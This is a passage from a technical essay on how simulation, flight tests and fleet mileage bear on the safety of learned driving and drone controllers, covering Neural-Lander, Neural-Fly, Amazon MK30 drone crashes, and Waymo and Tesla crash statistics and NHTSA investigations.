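HUGSIM and RealEngine build on DAVE-2's warped video. HUGSIM replaces the flat-ground assumption with Gaussian splatting, which fills a three-dimensional scene with many soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. It can then draw the scene from positions where no camera has been, with parked cars and lorries at roughly the right depth. The images are most reliable near the original route, because further away the simulator has to draw surfaces that the cameras hardly saw.

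Simulated traffic may not react to the tested car, even when the images are more realistic. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to drive in reconstructed scenes. In AlpaSim, the main simulator it uses, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, as they did for DAVE-2 ten years earlier. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the vehicle behind may hit it, though in reality that vehicle would have slowed down. This is one reason such tests count at-fault collisions separately, which requires a rule for deciding fault.

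A learned world model could deal with both problems at once. It is a network trained on driving recordings to predict how a scene continues. Given the planned path, it can generate the video that would follow, including the reactions of other drivers. Guan and colleagues list Bench2Drive-R and WorldDrive as early examples. They warn that the images and the behaviour of other road users each need their own validation, because a model can produce realistic video but get rare events or the effects of the car's own actions wrong.

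The last of these is another case of causal confusion, this time in the simulator. In recordings, people usually accelerate when the road ahead is clear. A world model trained on these recordings could learn that accelerating clears the road. If a planner then drove too fast in the simulator, the cars in front of it would move away. The model would be wrong in the dangerous cases, because recordings of careful drivers contain few of them.

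### How far simulated results carry over to the road

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to run the same controller in both. Bojarski and colleagues report an autonomy of about 98 percent for DAVE-2 on a typical road drive, but they publish no simulator score to compare it with. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella made such a comparison in *Mind the Gap!* (2022), using a small physical car and a detailed virtual copy. Some test results carried over, but the remaining differences could mislead anyone who tested only the virtual car. Driving a small car on an indoor track is very different from driving on a city street, but it would be surprising if the gap were smaller there.

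Results can also differ between simulators. Look reports that UniAD scores between 25.7 and 34.5 on different versions of HUGSIM, which also differ in their scenarios and scoring. This 8.8-point range is nearly as large as the 9.8-point gap between UniAD and the best conventional planner on a single version. Comparisons between planners on the same version can still be sound, but a score that varies this much between versions cannot serve as an estimate of how often a car would crash.

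The highest HUGSIM score in Look's comparison, 54.7, belongs to a planner that adapts to the simulator's images. Adapting is sensible for winning a benchmark, but it limits what the score shows about driving on the road. As with DAVE-2's warped training images, some of the improvement may come from adapting to the simulator's flaws.

Simulation becomes credible evidence for a claim when someone has checked it against reality for that claim. For a steering network, the first check is to give it a real image and a simulated one from the same position and compare the two steering commands. A person's judgment that the images look alike is a poor substitute, as Ghalan and colleagues' experience with a fog formula showed. NVIDIA's engineers could have made this check with equipment they already had, by warping the centre camera's image to a side camera's position and comparing the network's steering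 on the warped image with its steering on the side camera's real image.

A second check compares whole drives in the simulator with drives on the road. If the real car drifts 40 centimetres in a certain bend, the simulated one should drift by about as much in the same direction. The comparison should include drives that go wrong, because a simulator that never produces a failure will agree perfectly with a road test without failures. These drives must be different from those used to tune the simulator. Guan and colleagues add that a report of the result should state the exact version of the simulator, the controller that follows the planned path, any safety filter, and the number of runs. If the report leaves out the filter, for instance, a reader cannot tell whether the network or an emergency brake avoided a crash.

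Checks against real drives can make simulation trustworthy for lane keeping in ordinary conditions, where real examples are plentiful. These checks are much harder for the rare emergencies that make simulation attractive, because there are few real examples to compare with.

Neural-Lander has a simpler version of this problem. To simulate a landing, engineers must supply the air's force near the floor. If they use the network's own prediction f̂_a as the true force, the error f_a − f̂_a is zero at every height, and the simulated drone lands perfectly however wrong the network is. If they use a standard ground-effect formula instead, the simulation assumes steady airflow. But the drone has an advantage over the car, because a single instrumented landing measures the missing force directly.

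## Flight tests and landing accidents

Shi and colleagues tested Neural-Lander on the same 1.47-kilogram drone that had supplied its 350 seconds of training data. Seventeen motion-capture cameras tracked eight reflective markers on the drone to measure its position, velocity and tilt 100 times a second. The group recorded ten flights with Neural-Lander and ten with the conventional baseline controller, which had no neural network. Each flight included a take-off and a landing.

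### Take-off and landing

In each flight, the target height jumped from zero to one metre and later back to zero, while the planned velocity stayed at zero. The reference velocity therefore consists only of the correction for position error, so the desired descent speed decreases as the drone nears the floor, and the drone should land gently.

With the baseline, the drone stopped about 13 centimetres too high. A hovering drone comes to rest where the controller's downward push balances the extra lift from ground effect:

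K_v · Λ · height = extra lift

Shi and colleagues do not publish their controller gains, so this estimate uses the invented gains of 4 and 1.5 from the stability example. With those gains, 0.78 newtons of extra lift, about 5 percent of the drone's weight, would hold the drone at 13 centimetres. Neural-Lander reduced the height error to zero and sideways drift by up to 90 percent.

The 13 centimetres matter because something has to switch the motors off, and a drone that cut its motors at that height would hit the floor at about 1.6 metres per second. Liu and colleagues set the limit for a safe landing at 1 metre per second.

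The final height error of zero is weak evidence of a good landing, because the floor stops the drone. If the network overestimated the lift, the controller would command too little thrust and the drone would land harder, but its final height would still be zero. Touchdown speed would distinguish a hard landing from a soft one, but the group does not report it.

The baseline was also fairly weak. Engineers usually remove a constant error with an integral term, which applies a correction that grows the longer the error lasts. Shi and colleagues tried one and found that its performance depended heavily on the gain, especially on a moving path, but their only evidence for this is a video, with no error figures. A carefully tuned conventional controller might have narrowed the gap.

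### How much network the task needs

The standard formula for ground effect compares a rotor's thrust at height z with its thrust in open air at the same speed:

thrust near the floor / thrust in open air = 1 / (1 − μ · (D / 8z)²)

Here D is the rotor's diameter, and μ is 1 for a single rotor but needs tuning for several. For one rotor 24 centimetres across, the formula gives 0.1 percent of extra thrust at a height of one metre, 7 percent at 12 centimetres, 33 percent at 6 centimetres and infinite thrust at 3 centimetres. Shi and colleagues compared the formula and their network with forces measured while the drone hovered at several heights, and the network's predictions were much closer to the measurements. This is their most direct evidence that the predictions are accurate, but it covers only hovering, and they don't say whether they trained the network on the same measurements.

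The flight tests also included simpler models in place of the network. A constant force caused large errors during take-off, probably because the correction needed near the floor is wrong a metre above it. A linear function of the inputs reduced the height error, but not enough to land the drone. So the correction has to be nonlinear, but these tests don't show that it needs a network with four hidden layers, and a smaller one would be easier to verify.

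Flights without spectral normalization could end in a crash, but the group does not report how many such flights it made, how many crashed, or what the network predicted beforehand. It also does not publish the cap it chose for the Lipschitz constant, so readers cannot check whether the network that flew well met the proof's condition for repeated commands to converge.

The capped network's predictions for descents faster than 1 metre per second, the fastest in its training data, are smooth but could still be wrong. For example, it could predict 1.5 newtons throughout that range when the true force was 3. Testing the predictions would require flying the drone down at 1.5 metres per second, calculating the force f_a from the recording and comparing it with the prediction.

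### Across the edge of a table

In a harder test, the drone flew an ellipse every ten seconds, partly over a table and partly over open floor, so ground effect disappeared abruptly at the table's edge. Neural-Lander reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres.

For this test, a pilot flew the drone around the table to collect new data, and the group trained a new network that also takes the drone's horizontal position as input. The network therefore learned where this table stood. If someone moved the table by a metre, the network would predict extra lift over bare floor and miss it over part of the table. A delivery drone would instead need to measure the surface beneath it, and its correction would depend on that measurement.

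The table also tests whether the cap is too low, because a low cap would force the network to blur the edge. For example, if the lift fell by 1 newton over 5 centimetres, a prediction that could change by at most 10 newtons per metre would spread the drop over at least 10 centimetres. Only the capped network shows a clear boundary in the group's plots, so the cap was evidently high enough.

### What ten landings leave open

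Ten landings without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show at the same confidence that fewer than one landing in a thousand fails, the group would have needed about 3,000 landings without a failure, and the result would still apply only to this drone in this room.

Shi and colleagues did not fly the drone in outdoor wind, and they left tests with an array of fans to future work. The drone also carried no parcels. A 100-gram parcel would add nearly 1 newton of weight that neither the physics model nor the network's inputs account for. With the invented gains, an error of that size would pull the drone 16 centimetres below its planned path. Worn rotors would cause a similar error because they deliver less thrust than the model predicts.

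Over a sloping pad, one side of the drone is closer to the surface and gets more lift, which tips the drone over as well as pushing it up. Neural-Lander's network predicts only forces, and its designers assumed that the air's twisting effect stays small enough for the attitude controller to handle. They did not test it on sloping or moving pads, and the drone never had to find its position with its own camera, which could lose sight of the pad in dust or darkness.

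### Later flights with learned forces

Liu and colleagues' exploration method would address the untested descent speeds by having the drone work up to faster landings step by step. It outperformed methods based on Gaussian processes, but only in simulated landings.

Other successors applied the same idea to different forces. *Neural-Swarm* (2020) predicts how strongly the airflow from neighbouring drones pushes down on a drone flying beneath them, based on the neighbours' relative positions and velocities. Its network processes each neighbour separately and adds up the results, so it can handle different numbers of drones. In flight tests, it at least halved the worst height error. A worst case is more useful to a safety argument than an average, but this is only the worst error observed in the tests.

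*Neural-Swarm2* (2020) extends the method to teams of different drones and treats the ground as a special kind of neighbour, so one model covers both ground effect and the airflow from other drones. It also predicts these effects before take-off to plan paths on which the disturbance stays within a limit and the motors can supply the required thrust, which Neural-Lander's proof only assumes. The predictions run in real time on a small 32-bit microcontroller, so limited computing power does not rule out such networks on cheap drones.

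*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* addresses the wind that was missing from the Neural-Lander tests. Its estimate of the force has two parts:

f̂_a = φ · â

The first part, φ, is the output of a network that engineers train before flight, and it describes patterns in the aerodynamic force that all winds share. The second part, â, is a set of coefficients that mix these patterns, and the controller updates them during flight. During training, a second network learns to identify the wind from φ alone, and engineers adjust φ until it no longer can, so that information about the current wind has to go into â.

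The update uses two errors: the difference between the predicted force and the force calculated from the drone's motion, and the drone's distance from its planned path. Only the coefficients change in flight. Retraining the whole network would be too slow for a loop that runs about 100 times a second, and could produce unpredictable outputs that make the drone unstable.

The network needed only 12 minutes of flight data from six wind conditions. In wind-tunnel tests at up to 12.1 metres per second, the drone's average tracking error was 66 percent lower than with a conventional nonlinear controller. The drone also flew through gates slightly wider than itself, and outdoors using only its onboard sensors. It performed almost as well with a network trained on a different drone, so the method probably tolerates some wear and changes of equipment.

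Much of this improvement doesn't require a network. Neural-Fly's error was also 35 percent lower than INDI's, an existing method that estimates the unknown force directly from the drone's recent motion. If these averages can be combined, INDI alone removes about 48 percent of the conventional controller's error, and the network removes another 18 percentage points. For a delivery company, the network might not be worth the extra work of assuring its safety.

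The more recent error bounds have had little testing near the ground. Dubied and colleagues ran their landing-height tests in simulation, and Hirano and Tsukamoto's test used a real drone but did not include a landing.

### What adaptation does to a safety argument

Adaptation reduces the need to foresee every condition. A fixed network needs training data from wind similar to what it will encounter, whereas Neural-Fly can adjust to the wind during the flight. The disadvantage is that the controller in flight differs somewhat from the one that was tested. Neural-Lander's network always returns the same prediction for the same inputs, but Neural-Fly's prediction also depends on the coefficients â, which depend on the flight so far. A test programme therefore has to cover combinations of states and coefficients.

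Sensor errors can also affect the learned part of the controller. If vibration makes a 1.47-kilogram drone's measured acceleration wrong by 0.5 metres per second squared, the force calculated from it is wrong by about 0.7 newtons, and the controller starts to counteract a wind that isn't there. The drone's deviation from its intended position pushes the coefficients back towards the right values, but only if the position measurement is accurate.

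Wind can disturb sensors in this way. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on a test drone that met stronger wind than its designers had allowed for. The wind caused strong vibration in the navigation system, and the drone drifted sideways. Its software could not bring it back before it reached the outer boundary of its permitted area, where it cut its motors and fell, as designed. The manufacturer concluded that it had done too few tests in strong crosswinds. The drone was not using Neural-Fly, but an adaptive controller would have had to learn from the same disturbed measurements.

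Landing poses another problem for Neural-Fly because its network receives the drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands, but not its height. The controller would therefore treat ground effect as a sudden change in the wind, and its coefficients would need time to adjust, but a drone descending at 0.5 metres per second covers the last 20 centimetres in 0.4 seconds. Combining the two designs, with height as an input and coefficients that adapt to the wind, seems the obvious next step.

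The small number of coefficients makes adaptation easier to control. Engineers can record them throughout every flight and keep each one within fixed limits. Since the predicted force is φ multiplied by â, limiting both also limits the force the learned part can apply, whatever the sensor readings. The stability proof would then have a definite maximum error to work with, though the prediction could still be wrong.

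### Two drones that switched off in the air

Neural-Lander was tested on the assumption that the drone's height was known correctly. On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, because their software misjudged their height. According to Bloomberg's account in Claims Journal, *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the first drone was returning to its landing pad after a practice delivery when it cut the power to all six propellers at a height of 66 metres and fell. Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at about 56 metres.

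For one of the two drones, RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. In a statement quoted in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025), the NTSB adds that, between these two events, the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". It is therefore well established that new software produced a false height, other software registered this as a landing, and the motors stopped.

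The role of rain is less certain. Bloomberg reports that, according to NTSB documents, the update made the drones' lidar sensors easier for rain to confuse, and both drones were flying in light rain. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The NTSB's probable cause finding does not mention rain.

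Bloomberg's sources also blame the lack of backup sensors. The MK27, Amazon's previous model, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushes in when the drone lands. Its software treated the drone as landed only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, which normally drops parcels from about 4 metres up and doesn't land at customers' homes. The company called it irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the accident, and said it had found other ways to do what the switches did.

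The old arrangement would very probably have kept the motors running during this failure. Neither prong would have been touching anything at 66 metres, so two working switches would have outvoted the lidar. Switches can also fail, for example by sticking, as Amazon points out.

The NTSB did not mention a learned component in either its probable cause finding or its statement. The MK30 has a perception system that looks for a clear place to land in an emergency, but nothing published connects it to these crashes. Amazon declined to explain how the drone's altitude sensing works, so outsiders cannot rule out that it uses a neural network. The available evidence points to failures of sensing and conventional landing logic.

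Suppose Neural-Lander had the same false reading, with its height stuck at zero while it was high above the ground and its target height was also zero. The network would predict strong ground effect, and the controller would reduce thrust. With the invented gains and a predicted lift of 0.78 newtons, the drone would sink at only about 0.2 metres per second, as long as its velocity reading was still correct. A rule that stops the motors at zero height would make it fall instead. Shi and colleagues do not describe such a rule, and their theorem does not cover one, so a safety case for a landing drone would have to address touchdown detection separately.

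### Evidence after an update

The second crash followed the first so quickly because both drones had the same fault. Failure statistics usually treat each flight as a separate trial, but a bad update can affect a whole fleet at once. Safe landings with the old software therefore provide little evidence that updated software or a retrained network is safe.

Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025. It said the crashes were not the main reason, and later said that dust in Arizona could also interfere with an altitude sensor. The company changed the drone's software and, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, tested the changes in more than 5,000 flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved them in March, and deliveries resumed soon afterwards.

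Even if the altitude system had worked on all 5,000 flights, far more than the ten in the Neural-Lander paper, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700, at 95 percent confidence. At that failure rate, Amazon's goal of 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030 would mean about 300,000 failures annually. The real rate is probably much lower, but flight tests of this size cannot demonstrate it.

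Other accidents in Amazon's programme had different causes. In November 2023, an older drone ran out of power during an urgent landing because someone had installed a battery without enough charge, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023). The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) covers a collision in February 2025 during a test of the MK30's emergency landing. Staff had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area and flown another drone above the MK30.

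Delivery drones have also hit obstacles in commercial service. FLYING reports that two MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other in October 2025, and that another clipped an internet cable in Texas the next month while climbing away from a delivery. Another cable strike made the news in November 2026. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that the drone hit power lines and a garage near Detroit, and that the FAA is investigating.

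None of the causes established so far involves ground effect, the problem Neural-Lander was built to solve. More accurate control near the ground would not have helped a drone with an empty battery or an undetected cable in its path. These cases all come from one operator, Amazon, though. They also cannot be used to calculate an accident rate because, as of November 2025, Amazon had published no delivery total since passing 100 deliveries in 2023.

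## Road trials, fleet mileage and crash investigations

After the simulator tests, Bojarski and colleagues drove DAVE-2 on public roads in New Jersey. On a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the network steered about 98 percent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The driver handled those and the pedals. The team does not report how often the driver had to take over on these drives, or why. They also drove ten miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided motorway, with no takeovers.

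Ten clean miles are weak evidence. Suppose takeovers happen at random, at an average of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then

e^(−λ · n)

If the takeover rate λ is 0.3 per mile, the chance of driving ten miles without a takeover is e^(−3), or about 5 percent, and higher rates make such a drive less likely. The trial therefore rules out rates above 0.3 per mile at 95 percent confidence, but not a rate of 0.29, which is a takeover about every three and a half miles. This limit applies only to that motorway, in the traffic and weather of that drive.

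### How many miles a claim needs

The same formula, turned around, gives the distance a car must cover without an event to show that the event is rarer than a given rate:

miles needed = −ln(0.05) / rate

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the requirement is 3.0 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. One car driving day and night at 30 miles per hour would need more than a thousand years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Meeting the requirement would show only that the car is no more deadly than the average driver.

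Less severe crashes are more common, so claims about them require far fewer miles. At the human crash rates Waymo uses for the cities where it operates, 14 million miles without a serious injury would be enough, as would 1.9 million without an airbag going off or 0.8 million without any injury. In practice, no large fleet stays free of injuries, because other drivers run into its cars, so analysts compare rates instead.

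A low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths, because a car could be very good at avoiding minor crashes and still have a rare fault that kills someone.

### Starting from what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything except the miles. Engineers usually know more than that, from simulation, track tests and inspection of the design. Bayesian methods combine this earlier evidence with the mileage, but they normally require a full probability distribution over possible crash rates, which nobody can honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian methods ask for less. The engineer states one belief, that with probability θ the true rate is no higher than some good value ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. It places the whole of θ exactly at ε, and everything else just above p, the rate that the engineer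 wants to rule out. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θ · e^(−ε n) / (θ · e^(−ε n) + (1 − θ) · e^(−p n))

An engineer who starts out 90 percent sure that a self-driving car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate needs 76 million miles without a death to become 95 percent confident that it is no higher than the human rate. One who starts at 50 percent needs 300 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure, and one who starts at 10 percent needs about 524 million. Starting at 90 percent reduces the mileage required, but the reduction is valid only if that initial confidence is justified.

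Such a belief could come from simulated crash reconstructions. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the crashes all came from human mistakes, so the set includes none that only a computer would cause, which are the ones engineers have most reason to worry about.

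### What an update does to old miles

All these formulas assume that the crash rate stays constant while the miles accumulate. A software update can break this assumption, as it did for the two Amazon drones that fell within minutes of each other. If an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an update has introduced a fault serious enough to defeat the safety claim, no amount of driving with the old version can raise confidence in the new one above 90 percent. Tests comparing the two versions can reduce that 10 percent. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from miles driven with the new version.

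It is hard to collect enough miles on one software version to test a claim about deaths. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would drive 24 million miles on a version kept in service for six weeks. That is enough to test a claim about serious injuries but less than a tenth of what a claim about deaths requires. A long mileage record is therefore better evidence about a company's process for building and releasing software than about the version now in the car.

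### Waymo's driverless record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver or supervisor in the car, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The software can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. The cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras. Waymo trains its driving model end to end, but separate software checks each planned path, so the record reflects both together and is poor evidence for the safety of a network that drives without such checks.

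The crash counts come from reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required since 2021. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone inside or outside its car. It compares these with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

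| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone can't explain such a gap, even with so few crashes. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate is at least 85 percent below the benchmark, if the benchmark is right. Waymo takes this category from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't obtain the report, so the count could miss some crashes. If it missed two, the rate would still be about 91 percent below the benchmark.

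Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test its death rate statistically. If none of the serious crashes was fatal, Kalra and Paddock's formula would put the upper limit for 271.3 million miles at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the national rate of 1.09 that they used. One death would raise the limit well above that rate. The national rate is a rough comparison because it includes freeways and rural roads.

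### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checked Waymo's record with a different method. Crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report crashes at all. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narrative of every reported crash of a driverless-capable vehicle from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. After they removed duplicate reports, crashes on private property and crashes under manual control, 736 remained. They judged that only 22 percent of these merited a police report, even though they counted doubtful cases as meriting one.

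Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 percent. Waymo did best in Phoenix, where its rate was 76 percent below the human rate, compared with 35 percent below in San Francisco. The rates were about equal in Austin, but Waymo's figure there was based on two crashes.

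The researchers' judgments about which crashes were reportable were subjective, though at least two of the three had to agree on each. Police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes rated as reportable, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 16 percent of those rated as not reportable. The study is a credible check by people with no stake in Waymo's success, but it could not extend to Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo published its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a crash rate for Cruise, which had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the same data.

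### Which humans to compare with

Most objections to Waymo's figures concern its choice of benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, which raises its benchmark by nearly half. Most of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where it operates.

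Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, since busy streets do produce more crashes, but readers can reach the same conclusion without them. Waymo's own count of its injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, is 55 percent below even the much lower benchmark of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found across their four cities. The periods and cities don't match exactly, and the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

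Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted people in old cars. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a useful baseline but add that beating it doesn't make a vehicle "safe". Waymo replies that the average is what its cars replace, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. The study compared Waymo's cars with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which excludes old cars but not drunk drivers, and found that Waymo had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for injury.

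Empty vehicles create a subtler bias, because nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 81 percent of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for occupied cars. Comparing airbag deployments addresses this bias well, because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. That comparison also shows an 82 percent reduction.

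Some errors overstate the risk of automated driving. A collision between two human drivers counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Dividing Waymo's crashed vehicles by its miles and comparing the result with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes Waymo look much worse than it is.

Two gaps are harder to fix. The mileage data for human drivers don't show the time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night. None of the cities gets much snow, so the record can't support claims about snowy cities such as Minneapolis.

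Waymo also pools every software version it has used, arguing that dividing the data would leave groups too small to analyse. It drove more than four fifths of its miles after 2024, so older software has little effect on the total. Earlier studies cited by Teoh and colleagues found crash rates 64 percent below human drivers' in 2017 and 55 percent below in 2024. The methods differ, but the advantage appears to have persisted through many software updates.

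Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes varies widely by crash type. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. In the IIHS data on two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the Waymo was struck 13 times and struck the other vehicle twice. The other driver was surely at fault in some of these crashes, but a car that brakes unexpectedly can also cause one, and neither count can separate the two causes.

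### Tesla's supervised record

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is much closer to DAVE-2. Since version 12, one network has turned camera images into driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez say the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over immediately.

Tesla reports one "major collision" per 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged, according to Electrek, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Tesla defines a major collision, roughly, as one violent enough to set off an airbag. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) also gives the company's figures for manually driven Teslas, with and without active safety features such as automatic braking.

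| Driving | Miles per major collision | Multiple of US average |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 660,000 | 1.0 |
| Tesla, manual, no active safety | 855,000 | 1.3 |
| Tesla, manual, active safety | 2.2 million | 3.3 |
| Tesla, FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million | 8.0 |

Tesla advertises the eightfold advantage, but a Tesla without FSD already has a threefold one. Newer cars, different owners, automatic braking and different ways of counting crashes could all contribute to that threefold advantage. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman calls Tesla's November 2025 safety report "marketing puffery" and points out that, by Tesla's own account, the average US car is more than 12 years old. The fairer comparison is between the last two rows, which show a 2.4-fold advantage.

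Even that comparison mixes different roads, because people may use FSD more on highways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of studies behind its request for European approval, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features and gives separate results for each class of road. Over nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, major collisions were 40 to 69 percent less frequent with FSD. Early European figures also favor FSD. EVWire (2026) reports that FSD had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles between April and July, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 266.8 million. At the manual rate, FSD would have had between eight and nine. By the formula used for DAVE-2's ten miles, FSD's true rate was at least 65 percent lower than the manual rate.

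Chance is thus an unlikely explanation, but the comparison may still be biased because drivers choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at chaotic junctions, the most dangerous miles on each class of road are counted as manual driving. A stronger study would follow the same drivers through weeks with and without access to FSD, and count every crash in each week whether or not the system was on.

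Human supervision is a bigger problem with using these miles as evidence for driverless cars. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 errors that would otherwise end in a major collision, then one collision per 5.3 million miles means one such error every 53,000 miles. Without the human, the car would crash about twelve times as often as the average American. If drivers catch only half of the errors, it would crash about a quarter as often as the average American. Tesla's collision rates would be the same in both cases. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of data. That is 36 times Kalra and Paddock's figure, but no number of supervised miles can establish an unsupervised crash rate. They may still be valuable for training.

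### Crashes in glare and fog

Investigators start from individual crashes, so they can find a weakness that barely changes the overall crash rate. If a car drives 1 percent of its miles in glare and fog and crashes ten times as often per mile in those conditions, its overall crash rate rises by only 9 percent.

NHTSA's longest-running current investigation of FSD, opened in October 2024 after four crashes, concerns reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD is meant to detect when its cameras' visibility is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to recognize common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's files revealed further crashes of the same kind, in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead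 or never detected it. In simulations by Ghalan and colleagues, low sun also caused both networks trained in clear conditions to leave their lane, so the weakness is not unique to Tesla.

In a supervised system, failing to warn the driver is nearly as bad as failing to detect a car, because the driver has no reason to think that the network needs help. Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, which left cameras as the only way to see the road. It started work on a better detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

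NHTSA also learned that Tesla had been unable to uniformly identify all crashes with FSD engaged from its internal data and labels, and believes that this could have led to under-reporting. Any crash missing from Tesla's records could also be missing from its safety statistics.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that usually comes before a recall. In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for, among other things, everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", total monthly mileage in each driving mode, and details of any crash in reduced visibility in which FSD had been on during the last 15 seconds. The 15-second window includes crashes in which the driver took over from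 FSD just before impact.

### Red lights, school zones and a house in Texas

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, such as running a red light at an empty junction. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of such behaviour, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covered about 2.9 million Teslas and included cars that drove through red lights. In December it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which contained detailed questions about how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. Neither Tesla's nor Waymo's collision rates include traffic violations, which are far more frequent than deaths and so could reveal a faulty update within days.

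In June 2026 NHTSA began investigating a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies that a driver-assistance system was on. A driver has a motive to say so, and investigators cannot know whether it was true until they have the car's data.

Tesla's driverless service has a much shorter record. It started in Austin in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat. In September 2026, Tesla put the first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service there. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), to examine how Tesla had determined that the car meets federal safety standards. The audit concerns paperwork and does not allege a defect. In October, after a member of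 the public sent in videos, NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis had sped past schools. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) lists four incidents and no crashes in a fleet of about 1,000 cars. NHTSA had not yet decided whether the allegations justified a full investigation.

### What single crashes reveal

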